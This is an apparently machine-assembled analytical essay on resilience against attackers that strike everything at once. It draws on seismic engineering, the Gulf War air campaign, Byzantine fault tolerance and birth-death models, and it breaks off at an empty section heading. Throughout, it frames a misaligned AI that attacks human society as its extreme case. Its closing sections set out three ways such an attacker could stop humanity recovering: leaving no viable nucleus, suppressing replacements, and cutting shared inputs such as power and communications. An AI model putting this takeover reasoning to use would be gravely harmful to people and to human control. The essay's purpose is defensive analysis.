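# Redundancy and regenerative capacity as defences against an attacker that strikes everything at once

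## Two sources of resilience, and an attacker that aims at everything

Resilience is the ability of a system to keep working through damage or to recover soon afterwards. A system can get it from spare copies or from the ability to rebuild what it loses. For example, a freight company keeps its customer records only in a database with three identical backups in three cities. A law firm has no backups, but its clerks know the clients, and they could rebuild the records in a few weeks from the letters, invoices and contracts in its filing cabinets. When a disk fails, the freight company does far better, because a technician can switch to a backup without anyone noticing. But if an intruder with a stolen password gets into both firms and deletes every digital copy in one night, the freight company loses its records permanently, while the law firm has a difficult month rebuilding its own.

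The freight company had redundancy, meaning it held more copies than it needed so that it could lose some without harm. The law firm had regenerative capacity, the ability of what survives an attack to produce new leaders, members, equipment or institutions (here, new records). The intruder was a small-scale example of a total attacker, which tries to hit every copy of a target at nearly the same time so that none is left to take over. Whether such an attack succeeds depends on its coverage, the share of all targets it reaches and disables, so one forgotten backup on a laptop would have saved the freight company.

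Generals, engineers and counter-terrorism analysts have all worked on versions of this problem. People who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence consider an extreme version, in which a misaligned AI system (one that pursues goals its developers did not intend) might strike human society so fast and so widely that nobody could recover. Humanity has some eight billion members and many governments, farms and power stations, but large numbers are weak protection against an attacker that targets all of them. Much would then depend on what the survivors could rebuild.

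### Copies, regrowth and substitutes of a different kind

Michel Bruneau and colleagues drew related distinctions for earthquakes in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities* (2003), which gives resilience four properties. Robustness is the strength to withstand a given stress without losing function, and redundancy is the extent to which substitutes exist for whatever fails. Resourcefulness is the capacity to identify problems, set priorities and mobilize people, money and materials. Rapidity is the capacity to do all this in time to contain the losses.

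Of the qualities on this list, the freight company has redundancy, while the law firm has resourcefulness and rapidity, which both concern what people do after the damage. In practice, rapidity is a replacement rate, the speed at which a system replaces lost people, posts or equipment. Robustness fits neither category, but it affects coverage, because a target that an attack reaches but fails to disable does not count as covered.

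A second hospital is a sensible precaution against earthquakes, because an earthquake that wrecks one hospital may by chance spare another across town. An attacker that aims at everything will target both, so spare hospitals lose most of their value. The ability to set up a ward in a school gymnasium, however, remains useful as long as some doctors are alive.

Regrowth has to start from a surviving nucleus, the smallest group or stock left after an attack from which regrowth could begin. At the law firm, it might be one experienced clerk and half the filing cabinets. If only one clerk knows the clients, an attacker who learns this needs to remove only her. If any of twenty clerks would do, the firm has redundancy in its means of regrowth rather than in its records. So the two sources of resilience overlap, and regenerative capacity gives no immunity to total attack. Its advantage is that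 the attacker must find and remove everything from which the lost thing could regrow, and those things are usually more numerous and less obvious than the copies.

Identical copies can also share a weakness. One password opened all three of the freight company's backups, and engineers would call their deletion a common-cause failure, because a single weakness led to the loss of every copy. Biology offers a remedy besides copying and regrowth, which Edelman and Gally (2001) call "degeneracy" in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems*. It is the ability of structurally different elements to perform the same function or yield the same output. They find it at every level of living things, from genes to populations. In the genetic code, for example, several different three-letter sequences can specify the same amino acid.

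The immunology paper *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* uses boats as an illustration. A boat with two engines has redundancy, and a boat with sails and oars has degeneracy. Contaminated fuel stops both engines at once, whereas a torn sail doesn't affect the oars. According to a review titled *Degeneracy*, identical parts protect only against "more of the same" variations, such as one part wearing out or demand rising. Bruneau and colleagues' term "substitutes" would cover both boats. Redundancy and degeneracy need separate names when the attacker is deliberate, because an attacker who knows one way to stop an engine can stop any number of engines of that make, but needs a new method for the oars.

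Degeneracy has limits too. Sails and oars share a hull, so a torpedo destroys both. The hull is a shared input, something that many separate units need in order to work or regrow. In a modern society, the obvious examples are electricity and communications. A crew with oars also cannot build itself an engine. Degeneracy gives the defender time and makes the attack harder, but the system has to keep relying on the substitute unless the old function returns.

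### The starfish argument and what it assumes

The usual case for decentralization is that it leaves an attacker no single decisive target. Brafman and Beckstrom argue this in *Changing the Rules*, a short summary of their 2006 business book *The Starfish and the Spider*, by comparing the two animals. A spider dies if its head is cut off, but a starfish that loses an arm grows a new one, and the severed arm can grow a whole new body. Decapitation, which means killing or capturing an organization's leaders to disable it, should therefore work on centralized "spider" organizations and fail on decentralized "starfish" ones.

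The book's main historical comparison is between the Aztecs and the Apaches. Cortés met the Aztecs in 1519, and by 1521 their empire had collapsed. The Apaches held out for two hundred years against Spanish, Mexican and finally American armies. Their leaders, known as Nant'ans, led by example and could not command anyone. When the Spanish killed a Nant'an, another person took his place, and when they raided Apache villages, the Apaches became nomadic. ThinkAdvisor's *Starfish organizations* (2006) quotes the book's conclusion that decentralization made the Apaches "immune to attacks that would have destroyed a centralized society". The book also makes the stronger claim that a decentralized organization under attack tends to become even more open and decentralized. This is the first in a list of the book's principles that Films For Action (2011) published.

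The summary omits the smallpox that struck the Aztec capital during the war and the large indigenous armies that fought alongside Cortés, so its historical comparison does not isolate the effect of a central government. The starfish example also combines redundancy, which comes from having organs replicated in every arm, with regenerative capacity, which is the ability to grow back a lost arm. An attack that destroyed all the arms at once would show which of the two the animal's survival had depended on.

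Still, decentralized groups seem to frustrate many real attackers. Their advantage depends on three assumptions: the attacker cannot find every unit, cannot hit them all at once, and does not stay to prevent regrowth.

Concealment accounts for much of the resilience in Brafman and Beckstrom's examples. The Apaches had almost no towns. The file-sharing program eMule, which appeared after record companies had sued Napster and Kazaa out of business, had no offices, paid staff or servers, and nobody knew who had written it. The sociologist Nick Crossley makes a related point about networks in an article for CREST, a British centre for research on security threats. A very large network held together by a few highly connected hubs withstands random damage, because a random hit almost never lands on a hub, but it is fragile against deliberate attacks on the hubs. A network with evenly spread ties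 has no hubs to target. This helps a great deal against an attacker who can strike only a few times, but one who can find and reach every node doesn't need to know which ones are hubs.

In all of the examples, the attacker struck the targets one after another. After the record companies brought down Napster, Kazaa appeared, and after they brought down Kazaa, eMule appeared. The Spanish killed one Nant'an and then faced his successor. The defenders had time to learn between attacks. Groups need that time to decentralize further in response, and a group that loses all its members on the same night doesn't have it.

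An attacker that stays after the first strike can keep up the pressure and remove replacements as they appear, which is generally called suppression. The end of Apache independence may be an example. Brafman and Beckstrom credit an American government programme that gave the Nant'ans cows to distribute. In their account, control over a scarce resource gave these symbolic leaders real power, which made the Apaches more centralized and easier to control. But the cows were compensation for moving to reservations, where the Apaches were easy to find. It is at least as plausible that they lost their independence once they could no longer hide and the government no longer left.

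Crossley explains why an attacker would need to stay. People, unlike the components of a machine, notice an attack. They repair the damage, deal with whatever made them vulnerable and retaliate. Removing key members of a terrorist network may therefore hinder its activity for a while without stopping it. Crossley gives no figures for this, and his claim assumes that enough members remain to repair the damage.

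### Serial and parallel attack

Air forces have thought hard about how to hit everything at once. *Effects-Based Operations* (Deptula, 2001), an essay by an American general who helped plan the air campaign of the 1991 Gulf War, distinguishes serial from parallel attack by analogy with electrical circuits. In a series circuit, the current must pass through each bulb before it reaches the next, while in a parallel circuit it reaches all of them at virtually the same moment. A serial attack takes targets one after another, starting with early-warning radars, then moving to airfields, operations centres and missile sites, and finally to the leadership that those defences protect. A parallel attack hits all important targets at once.

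An attack on everything at once leaves the defender less time to recover. In the Second World War, the Allied campaign against Germany's ball-bearing and aircraft industries took seven months, the one against its transport took five and the one against its oil took six. Deptula argues that while the bombers concentrated on one industry, the Germans could restore the others. The plan for the first 24 hours against Iraq contained 152 targets, in addition to regular army units and surface-to-air missile sites, with over 50 of them in the first 90 minutes. The American Eighth Air Force had hit fewer targets than that 152 in all of 1942 and 1943. The planners meant to strike faster than Iraq could repair, adapt or find alternatives, and Deptula judges that they succeeded.

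Precision weapons and stealth made this possible. In the opening hours, 41 conventional aircraft went to the Basra area so that eight of them could bomb three aimpoints. The rest jammed radars, suppressed missiles and guarded against fighters. At the same time, 20 stealthy F-117s set out for 37 aimpoints elsewhere.

The planners also covered more targets by trying to disable each one rather than destroy it. An early version of the plan assigned all 16 available F-117s to two air-defence command centres, eight to each, to destroy the bunkers. Intelligence officers then found that Iraq had four such centres, each with three to five subordinate centres, and there were too few aircraft to destroy them all at once. One planner pointed out that if a 2,000-pound bomb went off at the far end of their own building, they might well survive, but they would leave. The new plan therefore put no more than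 two aircraft loads on any one centre, and the F-117s flew 42 sorties against 76 targets on the first day. Attacking the electricity supply saved even more force, because Baghdad's air defences shared it, and cutting their power took much less force than destroying each radar and launcher. Some Iraqi plant managers even shut down their stations to avoid being bombed.

An attacker with limited means can therefore hit more targets by disabling them instead of destroying them, but the staff who abandon a bunker survive, and a power station that has merely shut down can start again. Disabling targets leaves more to regrow from and commits the attacker to striking again. After the Iraqi grid went down, the planners kept up strikes on electrical sites at a maintenance level.

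Deptula was an advocate as well as a participant, and his evidence concerns paralysis over weeks. A shorter version of the argument, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Firing for Effects*, acknowledges that intelligence about an enemy "never will be total", that the enemy will try to undo the effects, and that more than one round of attack may be needed. Coverage also varied with the kind of target. The Los Angeles Times' *Air Power--No Magic Bullet*, on an official survey of the campaign, points out that an airfield, a ministry or a palace is much easier to hit than a mobile missile launcher, and that open desert suits the attacker better than mountains and forest. The list of 152 targets also included only those the planners knew about.

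Colonel John Warden and his Pentagon staff drew up the original, more ambitious plan for the campaign, Instant Thunder, which West (1999) describes in *Warden and the Air Corps Tactical School*. Warden insisted that destroying Iraq's electricity, retail petroleum and weapons of mass destruction would leave its leaders unable to resist American policy. Critics answered that air power did not win the war by itself. Saddam Hussein lost Kuwait but stayed in power until the American-led invasion of 2003.

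### People, organization and control

Most of Iraq's people survived the parallel attack, and so did its government, in the sense that officials went on giving orders and other officials went on obeying them. But Iraq could not hold Kuwait or defend its own airspace. Deptula notes that the Iraqi air force could still launch individual sorties during the war, but that these had negligible effect. That was the point of a strategy meant to control the enemy more than to destroy him.

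So at least three things may survive an attack: people, their ability to organize, and their ability to contest control with the attacker. Each depends on the one before it, but the earlier ones can survive without the later ones. The Aztec state was gone by 1521, yet well over a million people in Mexico speak its language today. The Apaches survived as a people but lost the independence they had defended for two centuries. Decentralizing to avoid attack makes a group harder to kill, but CREST points out that it also slows communication and weakens coordination, which quite possibly leaves the group less able to win anything back.

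Evidence about one level is therefore not evidence about the others, and much of the evidence people cite on resilience concerns only one. A count of the militant groups that still existed some years after losing a leader is about organization, and a reconstruction of how a population recovered from a plague is about people. Neither would settle whether the survivors of an attack could retake a country's power stations and communications from whoever had seized them. Evidence from campaigns against whole leaderships, such as those against Hezbollah in 2024 and Iran in 2026, needs the same care. With an AI attacker, the gap between levels could be very wide. Many millions of people might survive the first attack and keep their families and villages going, but never again have a say in who runs the world.

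## Mathematical models of copies and of regrowth

A few short formulas show how much protection spare copies give, how many people an attack would miss, and whether those people could rebuild what they had lost. Nobody knows the right inputs for an attack on a whole society, so the numbers below are illustrations, not forecasts. They are useful mainly for showing which inputs greatly affect the results and which barely matter.

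### Copies that fail separately and copies that fail together

Suppose a system works as long as at least one of its $n$ copies works, and each copy fails with probability $p$ over some period. If the copies fail independently, so that one failure makes the others no more likely, they all fail with probability $p^n$. With ten copies and $p = 0.5$, that probability is $0.5^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. An eleventh copy would halve it.

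In 1956 John von Neumann showed how to build a dependable circuit from gates (the elementary switches of a computer) that sometimes give the wrong output. As Saia explains in *How to Build a Reliable System from Unreliable Components*, errors accumulate from each level of the circuit to the next, so copying every gate and taking one majority vote at the end isn't enough. Von Neumann added a layer of voting gates after every level, which shrinks the share of wrong signals before they can build up. A circuit that would need $m$ perfect gates then needs on the order of $m \log m$ unreliable ones, a modest increase. Saia also points out that the method works only if the faults are uncorrelated.

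Now give the copies a shared weakness. With probability $c$, something happens that disables all of them at once, and otherwise they fail independently as before. The chance of losing everything becomes

$$c + (1-c)\,p^n$$

With $c = 0.05$ and the same ten copies, this is about 0.051 instead of 0.001, so a one-in-twenty chance of a shared failure makes total loss about fifty times more likely. Ten more copies would lower the figure only from 0.0509 to 0.0500, and no number of copies can bring it below $c$. Cutting $c$ to 0.01 lowers it to 0.011 with no extra copies. For the freight company, $c$ was the chance that an intruder got hold of the one password, and a fourth backup behind the same password would have made no difference.

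Reliability engineers usually handle such common-cause failures with the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat attribute its status as the de facto standard to its place in IEC 61508, an international safety standard. The model divides the failure rate $\lambda$ of each channel (one of several redundant sensors, valves or controllers) into an independent part and a common-cause part. Beta, written $\beta$, is the common-cause part as a share of the total. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, apply it to a pair of identical channels, such as two pressure sensors, either of which can shut down a plant. If engineers test both sensors at regular intervals of length $\tau$, the average probability that neither responds in an emergency is approximately

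$$\frac{[(1-\beta)\lambda\tau]^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda\tau}{2}$$

The squared term covers separate failures and the other term covers shared ones. If $\lambda\tau = 0.02$, roughly a 2% chance that a given sensor fails between tests, and $\beta = 0.1$, separate failures contribute about 0.0001 to the total and shared failures contribute 0.001. Shared causes therefore account for about nine-tenths of the times both sensors fail, even though they cause only a tenth of each sensor's failures.

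A beta of 0.1, or 10%, is at the high end of normal practice. The checklist in IEC 61508 gives values of 0.5% to 5% for logic units and 1% to 10% for sensors and valves, while an older checklist, proposed by Humphreys in 1987, allows values from 0.1% to 30%. In the example with ten copies, each copy fails with probability 0.525, of which the shared cause contributes 0.05, so beta is a little under 0.1.

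As Rausand and Lundteigen note, the beta-factor model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel. This is pessimistic for accidents, since a flood or a bad batch of parts often spares at least one channel. For deliberate attacks, the usual values of beta are probably too low, because engineers estimate them from checklists about design, training and environment, for plants where nobody is searching for the shared weakness. Rausand and Lundteigen list the shared features that make channels fail together, including design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location. Attackers can use such a list to find weaknesses, just as engineers can use it to decide what to vary between channels.

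An attacker also needs to find only one shared weakness. Suppose the copies share twenty, and the attacker has an independent 5% chance of finding each. Then $c$ is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or about 0.64. Each added weakness lowers the chance that the attacker finds none, just as each added copy lowered the chance of losing them all in the defender's formula.

Lewis argues in *The Many Faces of Resilience* that a universal communication protocol, TCP/IP, has made the internet a monoculture in which "an attack on one server is an attack on all servers". This is true of any flaw in the part that all servers share, but it is an exaggeration overall, since servers run different software on top of the protocol and most flaws affect only some of it. Lewis traces such monocultures to competition, in which the fittest product drives out the rest, and to the pursuit of efficiency. If he is right, $c$ tends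 to rise over time unless someone works to keep it down.

Some of the remedies are fairly cheap. Castro and Liskov, in *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance and Proactive Recovery* (2002), describe a system that keeps an online service running on several computers, called replicas, even when some of them behave maliciously. They acknowledge that any replication brings little benefit when the replicas' failures are strongly correlated, and that their own method cannot mask a software error that strikes them all at once. They suggest running different software on each replica and having different people administer them, in different places and with different configurations. This amounts to replacing some redundancy with degeneracy.

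### When people are the copies

In the formulas so far, $p$ and $c$ stay the same however many copies there are. With people and organizations, that may not hold.

The political scientist Martin Landau made a well-known case for duplication in government in his 1969 article *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap*. He starts with a flight on which something went wrong with the rudder. The pilot landed safely by using other features of the aircraft, and Landau concludes that an airliner is reliable and adaptable because it is so redundant. He also argues, in a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021), that an organization with only the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. The formula $p^n$ leaves out this benefit of copies, since two offices that disagree know that one of them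 is wrong. The rudder story, though, supports degeneracy more than duplication, because the pilot steered with different parts rather than a second rudder.

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) identified three ways in which extra guards could make a site less secure: common-mode error, social shirking and overcompensation. In the formulas, each of these makes $p$ or $c$ grow with $n$.

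Common-mode error occurs when an added part can bring down the whole system, as when a new guard is secretly working for the thieves. If one recruit in a hundred is an insider, a force of ten has about a 10% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance. Social shirking occurs when each guard relaxes because others are watching. Suppose three guards each miss an intruder half the time, so that all three miss him with probability 0.125. If doubling the force makes each guard careless enough to miss him 80% of the time, all six miss him with probability 0.26, so the larger force misses him about twice as often. Overcompensation occurs when managers who feel well protected take more risks elsewhere.

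How often this happens is less clear. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system with a growing number of guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's arguments show only that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. The numbers in the previous paragraph are consistent with Bunn's view. If each guard became only slightly careless, missing an intruder 60% of the time instead of 50%, all six would miss him with probability 0.047, well below 0.125. Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticises earlier work on redundant agencies more generally for taking their behaviour as given and so ignoring how they react to one another.

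### How many targets an attack would miss

If a total attacker strikes $n$ targets and each escapes with probability $q$, the expected number of survivors is $nq$. The research institute RAND uses a figure of 99.99% coverage in scenarios examined in a later section, which means that $q$ is 0.0001. About 820,000 of the world's 8.2 billion people would then survive. But if 5,000 senior officials run a large country, the same coverage would leave an average of 0.5 survivors among them. If each person's escape is independent of the others', the chance that no official survives is $(1-q)^{5000}$, or about 61%.

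| Coverage | Expected survivors of 8.2 billion people | Expected survivors of 5,000 officials | Chance that no official survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million | 50 | practically zero |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million | 5 | 0.7% |
| 99.99% | 820,000 | 0.5 | 61% |

So numbers protect the species much better than they protect any leading group. An increase in coverage from 99% to 99.99% would be a further catastrophe for humanity, but it would still leave hundreds of thousands of people. The same increase among the officials would quite possibly leave no government, whereas 99% coverage would leave a depleted one.

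The calculation unrealistically uses one value of $q$ for everyone. An attacker would probably put more effort into finding a defence minister than a shepherd, and the minister may have a bunker. The calculation also treats escapes as independent, whereas people tend to escape in groups. An attack that misses a submarine misses its whole crew. If all 5,000 officials shared one bunker with a 1-in-10,000 chance of escaping, the expected number of survivors would still be 0.5, but the chance that none survived would rise from 61% to 99.99%.

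Grouping can also greatly improve the prospects for regrowth without changing the expected number of survivors. If 820,000 people survived at random, a town of 50,000 would have about five of them, and they could not operate most of the equipment around them. If the 820,000 were instead on a few islands that the attack had missed, they would still have their neighbours, doctors and farms.

### Whether a small nucleus grows or dies out

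The standard model for the fate of a small group is the birth-death process. Each surviving member produces a new member at an average rate $b$, the replacement rate, and disappears at an average rate $d$, the loss rate. A "birth" could be a child, a recruit to a resistance movement or a machine tool built with an existing one.

To find the chance that the group eventually dies out, start with a single member and call the probability that its whole line of descendants ends $x$. The next thing to happen to this member is either a loss or a birth. A loss has probability $d/(b+d)$ and ends the line. A birth has probability $b/(b+d)$ and leaves two lines, which must both end, and the chance of that is $x^2$. Therefore

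$$x = \frac{d}{b+d} + \frac{b}{b+d}\,x^2$$

The solutions are $x = 1$ and $x = d/b$. If $b$ exceeds $d$, a single line dies out with probability $d/b$, and otherwise extinction is certain. A nucleus of $s$ members consists of $s$ separate lines, so it dies out with probability $(d/b)^s$ when $b$ exceeds $d$.

If $b = 1.2$ and $d = 1.0$, members replace themselves slightly faster than they disappear. A lone survivor's line still dies out with probability 0.83, but a nucleus of 10 dies out with probability 0.16 and a nucleus of 50 with probability 0.0001. Even a weak tendency to grow is enough once a few dozen members are left, because every member's line would have to die out.

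Suppose the attacker stays and hunts the survivors, which raises $d$ to 1.3. The loss rate rises by less than a third, but extinction becomes certain for a nucleus of any size. Suppression can therefore matter more than the first strike. An attacker who cannot find the last fifty members may not need to find them, as long as it can keep removing members slightly faster than the rest replace them.

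Extinction that is certain under continued suppression can still take a long time, and the attacker may leave before it happens. With $d = 1.0$, a member lasts one unit of time on average, which might be a few months for a clandestine commander or several decades for a person living in peace. If the attacker keeps $d$ at 1.3 for 20 of these units and then leaves, so that $d$ returns to 1.0, the full solution of the model gives a nucleus of 50 about a 66% chance of dying out, compared with 0.01% if the attacker had never stayed. The same nucleus reaches even odds of extinction after about 15 units of suppression, and a nucleus of 820,000 reaches them after about 110. The larger nucleus has more than sixteen thousand times as many members but lasts only about seven times as long, because steady suppression removes a constant proportion of whatever is left.

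The model treats members as interchangeable, although a group of fifty with two doctors is better off than one with none. It keeps $b$ and $d$ constant, which ignores the possibility that members learn to hide better or that the attacker learns to search better. It also has the same flaw as $p^n$, because it assumes that losses are independent. A famine, an epidemic or a second strike would hit all fifty members together, making the risk of extinction far higher than 0.0001.

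The process also assumes that new members come only from existing ones. This is true of people, but leaders come from the population at large, so an organization can lose every leader and still appoint new ones the following week. If it fills $m$ posts a month and each holder lasts $1/d$ months on average, the number of filled posts settles around $m/d$. With 100 appointments a month and an average tenure of one month, about 100 posts are filled. An attacker who triples the loss rate reduces this to about 33, but the number never stays at zero. For leaders, the relevant nucleus is everyone who could do the job and whom others would obey. The attacker has to eliminate that whole pool, prevent the organization from appointing replacements, or accept that the organization will be weakened but survive.

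### Minimum size and the time regrowth takes

In the simple birth-death process, a single survivor can start a new population. Real groups often need more, because their members depend on one another to find mates, share work or defend themselves. Ecologists call this the Allee effect, after the American zoologist Warder Allee. In its strong form, it creates a minimum viable size below which the group shrinks even if nobody attacks it. A common equation for the growth of a group of size $N$ is

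$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(\frac{N}{A} - 1\right)\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

Here $r$ sets the speed, $A$ is the minimum viable size and $K$ is the largest size the surroundings can support. Growth is positive only between $A$ and $K$. If $A$ is 1,000, a group of 900 dies out while a group of 1,100 recovers, although the two would look almost the same the day after the attack.

Institutions have such thresholds too. An operating theatre needs a surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses, and two surgeons cannot run it alone for long. A semiconductor industry probably needs many thousands of specialists and suppliers. So the same group of survivors could be above the minimum for a village, below it for a modern hospital system, and far below it for making computer chips. A later section covers the smallest viable human population, which is a separate empirical question.

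The threshold applies to each isolated group as well as to the total. The 820,000 people in the coverage example may be more than enough to sustain the species if they can find one another, but if they were split into separate groups of five, almost all of the groups would be below any plausible minimum. Whether they could meet would depend on roads, fuel and radio, so an attacker who disabled transport and communications could split one large population into many groups too small to be viable, without killing anyone else.

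A nucleus that does grow still needs time. At a steady growth rate $r$, the time to get from $s$ members back to $N$ is

$$\frac{\ln(N/s)}{r}$$

Growth from 820,000 people to 8.2 billion is a ten-thousandfold increase, and $\ln(10{,}000)$ is about 9.2. Dividing by the growth rate gives a recovery time of about 920 years at 1% a year, or about 460 at 2%. An organization can recover much faster. A militia reduced from 5,000 members to 50 that grows by 10% a month is back to full strength in a little under four years.

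These figures assume uninterrupted growth and count only people, not their skills. Pilots and engineers take years to train, and the people who trained the last generation may be dead. But survivors could run a functioning state long before they numbered billions, since the world had fewer than a billion people for most of recorded history. Nine centuries of regrowth is slow but tolerable after an asteroid impact, and much more dangerous if the attacker remains and can use that time to consolidate its position.

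### The recovery window

Computer security researchers have worked out how a system can survive an attacker who eventually reaches every part of it. *How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) introduced what is now called the mobile adversary. Earlier research on secure computation had limited the attacker to a fixed share of the machines over the life of the system. The mobile adversary can move between machines and eventually corrupt all of them, but it can control no more than a constant fraction in any one round.

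Ostrovsky and Yung model the attacker as placing pebbles on machines. It has enough pebbles for a fraction of the network, and at the start of each round it may place them on any machines it chooses. The attacker fully controls a machine with a pebble on it and can read its whole memory. When the attacker removes the pebble, the machine reboots and loads a clean copy of its program from memory that the attacker cannot alter.

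Rebooting a machine removes the attacker, but the attacker keeps what it has learned. Suppose the network protects a secret by splitting it into shares, one for each machine, so that no small group of shares reveals anything. A mobile adversary could collect one share this week and another next week until it had enough to recover the secret. In Ostrovsky and Yung's solution, the machines keep replacing the shares without changing the secret.

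For example, let the secret be 7, and hide it as the starting value of the line $7 + 3x$. Machines 1, 2 and 3 hold the values of the line at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these shares fix the line and thus reveal the secret, while one alone does not. In the next round the machines jointly add a random line that starts at zero, say $-5x$. The new line is $7 - 2x$, the new shares are 5, 3 and 1, and every honest machine erases its old share. An attacker who took the 10 from machine 1 in the first round and the 3 from machine 2 in the second would draw a line through the two and find that it starts at 17, which is wrong. (The real scheme uses longer polynomials and arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that a partial collection reveals nothing at all.)

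The guarantee holds only if infection spreads no faster than the machines recover. Otherwise the whole system is eventually infected, which Ostrovsky and Yung call "a hopeless case". This resembles the condition that $b$ must exceed $d$. The guarantee also requires that every machine have some memory the attacker can never corrupt, and that the machines keep exchanging messages, because a pause of even a few rounds lets the attacker in. In the terms used here, the model assumes that the defender has a surviving nucleus, the incorruptible memory, and that a shared input, communication, will last.

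Castro and Liskov turned this idea into working software. Their system tolerates any number of faults over its lifetime, provided that fewer than a third of its replicas become faulty within one "window of vulnerability". The limit is a third because any two operations must have at least one correct replica in common to carry information from one to the next. If up to $f$ of $n$ replicas may be faulty, the service cannot wait for more than $n - f$ replies, since the faulty replicas may never answer. Any two sets of $n - f$ replicas share at least $n - 2f$ members, of which $f$ may send false replies, so $n - 3f$ must be at least 1. Four replicas can therefore tolerate one fault at a time, and seven can tolerate two.

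Each replica restarts on a timer and checks its program and data against the others, even if nothing seems wrong. This is called proactive recovery, and Castro and Liskov consider it necessary because a corrupted replica may go on behaving normally until the attacker has a third of them. The restarts are staggered so that the service stays up. The length of the window is

$$T_v = 2T_k + T_r$$

where $T_k$ is the longest interval between changes of the secret keys that authenticate messages, and $T_r$ is the longest time between a replica's failure and its recovery. With new keys every 15 seconds and recovery within five minutes, the window is five and a half minutes.

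With 100 replicas, the system can tolerate 33 faults in a window. If the window is ten minutes long, an attacker who corrupts three replicas a minute controls at most about 30 at any time. The service would keep giving correct answers however long this continued, even after a year and more than one and a half million corruptions. An attacker who raised the rate by a third, to four a minute, would pass the limit in under nine minutes.

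A total attacker can therefore succeed without destroying more than a patient one does, provided it does enough damage in the window before losses are replaced. Parallel attack from the air was also meant to fit enough damage into this window. For a human organization, the window is the time it takes to notice a loss, choose a replacement and get the replacement working, which may be hours for a well-drilled military command and months for a ministry.

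An attacker can also lengthen the window by flooding the network to delay recovery. Castro and Liskov admit that they can guarantee no limit on $T_v$ during such a denial-of-service attack. They suggest that replicas time their recoveries and alert an administrator if one takes too long. Alternatively, the attacker can prepare slowly, hide its progress, and then act everywhere at once. Regular restarts defend against this, and the closest human equivalent may be rotating staff through sensitive posts, whether or not anyone suspects them.

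Both models favour the defender in one respect. Castro and Liskov assume that each replica has a secure chip, some protected memory and a timer that an attacker cannot change without physical access. This is reasonable against remote hackers, but much less so against an attacker with soldiers or robots, who can smash the machines so that they cannot reboot.

Some methods for repairing networks rely on a similar assumption about timing. Saia describes an algorithm, the Forgiving Tree, that keeps a network connected while an adversary deletes one node at a time and waits for each repair. Each node distributes parts of a "will" among its neighbours in advance. The will contains instructions for how they should link up if the node is deleted. After any sequence of these deletions, the surviving network stays connected and no node has more than three extra links. Each repair takes constant time.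 If the adversary deleted a node together with all the neighbours that held its will, no node would be left to carry out the instructions. Simulations of network attacks, covered in the next section, can vary this timing.

### Three ways to defeat regrowth

The models suggest that an attacker could prevent recovery by leaving no viable nucleus, by suppressing replacements faster than they appear, or by destroying an input that all the survivors need.

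It is extremely hard to attack a whole species and leave no nucleus for regrowth. To leave fewer than one survivor on average out of 8.2 billion people, an attack could miss no more than about one person in eight billion. The task is somewhat easier if a group needs a minimum size to survive. If groups below 1,000 always died out, an attack that reached roughly 99.99999% of people would be enough, and it could reach fewer if the survivors were scattered. An attack on a leadership of 5,000 that missed one in 10,000 would more often than not leave no leaders, though the population could still supply successors.

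Suppression requires much less initial coverage but a continuing presence. The attacker has to find new members as they appear and keep $d$ above $b$ until the nucleus dies out. It also has to survive in the meantime. The birth-death process leaves out this risk because the survivors in that model never fight back.

Destroying a shared input lowers $b$ for everyone at once and may require hitting relatively few targets. With $b = 1.2$ and $d = 1.0$, losing one-sixth of the group's ability to replace its members makes extinction certain, whatever the size of the nucleus. If replacement depends on electricity, the attacker might cause this loss without finding any survivors. The calculation assumes that the input stays lost and has no substitute. People can often repair a power line or go back to wood stoves and hand tools, so the attacker may have to attack again or choose an input that is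 harder to replace.

An attacker can also combine these methods, which may work even when each would fail alone. Suppose it raises the loss rate $d$ by 10%, from 1.0 to 1.1. The group still grows, because the replacement rate $b$ is 1.2. If it instead damages the shared input enough to cut $b$ by 10%, to 1.08, the group still grows because $d$ is 1.0. If it does both, losses of 1.1 exceed replacements of 1.08, and the group eventually dies out unless the pressure eases or the survivors adapt.

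## Simulations and laboratory experiments on attack and recovery

The formulas so far give the number of survivors but not which of them can still reach each other. A government that has lost a tenth of its staff may carry on almost normally, or it may stop working if that tenth included everyone who passed messages between ministries. Simulations can capture this difference by representing a system as a network of nodes (people, computers or power stations) joined by links, and removing nodes until the network breaks up. Some also let the network regrow.

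### Networks that cannot regrow

Albert, Jeong and Barabási (2000), in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks*, compared two artificial networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. In the first, links were placed at random, which spread them fairly evenly among the nodes. In the second, which they call scale-free, new nodes were more likely to link to nodes that already had many links, so a few nodes became hubs. They removed nodes either at random or in order from most to least connected, and did not replace them.

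Random failure of 5% of the nodes in the hub network didn't change the average distance between the rest, counted in links, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Deliberate attack broke the hub network into small fragments after removing about 18% of its nodes, compared with 28% for the evenly linked network. A real map of the internet, with 6,209 nodes, was even more fragile. It withstood the random loss of 2.5% of its nodes but fell apart when an attack removed about 3%, or fewer than 200 nodes. The other 97% were undamaged but could no longer reach most of the network.

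If nothing grows back, removing the same 18% of nodes over a year or in one second leaves the same network. A static simulation therefore also models a parallel attack, with coverage equal to the share of nodes removed. *Topology, robustness, and structural controllability of the Brazilian Federal Police criminal intelligence network* applies this to police work. A criminal network takes some characteristic time to reorganise after a raid, and if the police could strike again before then, they could treat it as static and ignore its ability to recover. The Brazilian data were a single snapshot, so they could not be used to measure that time.

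### Networks that replace what they lose

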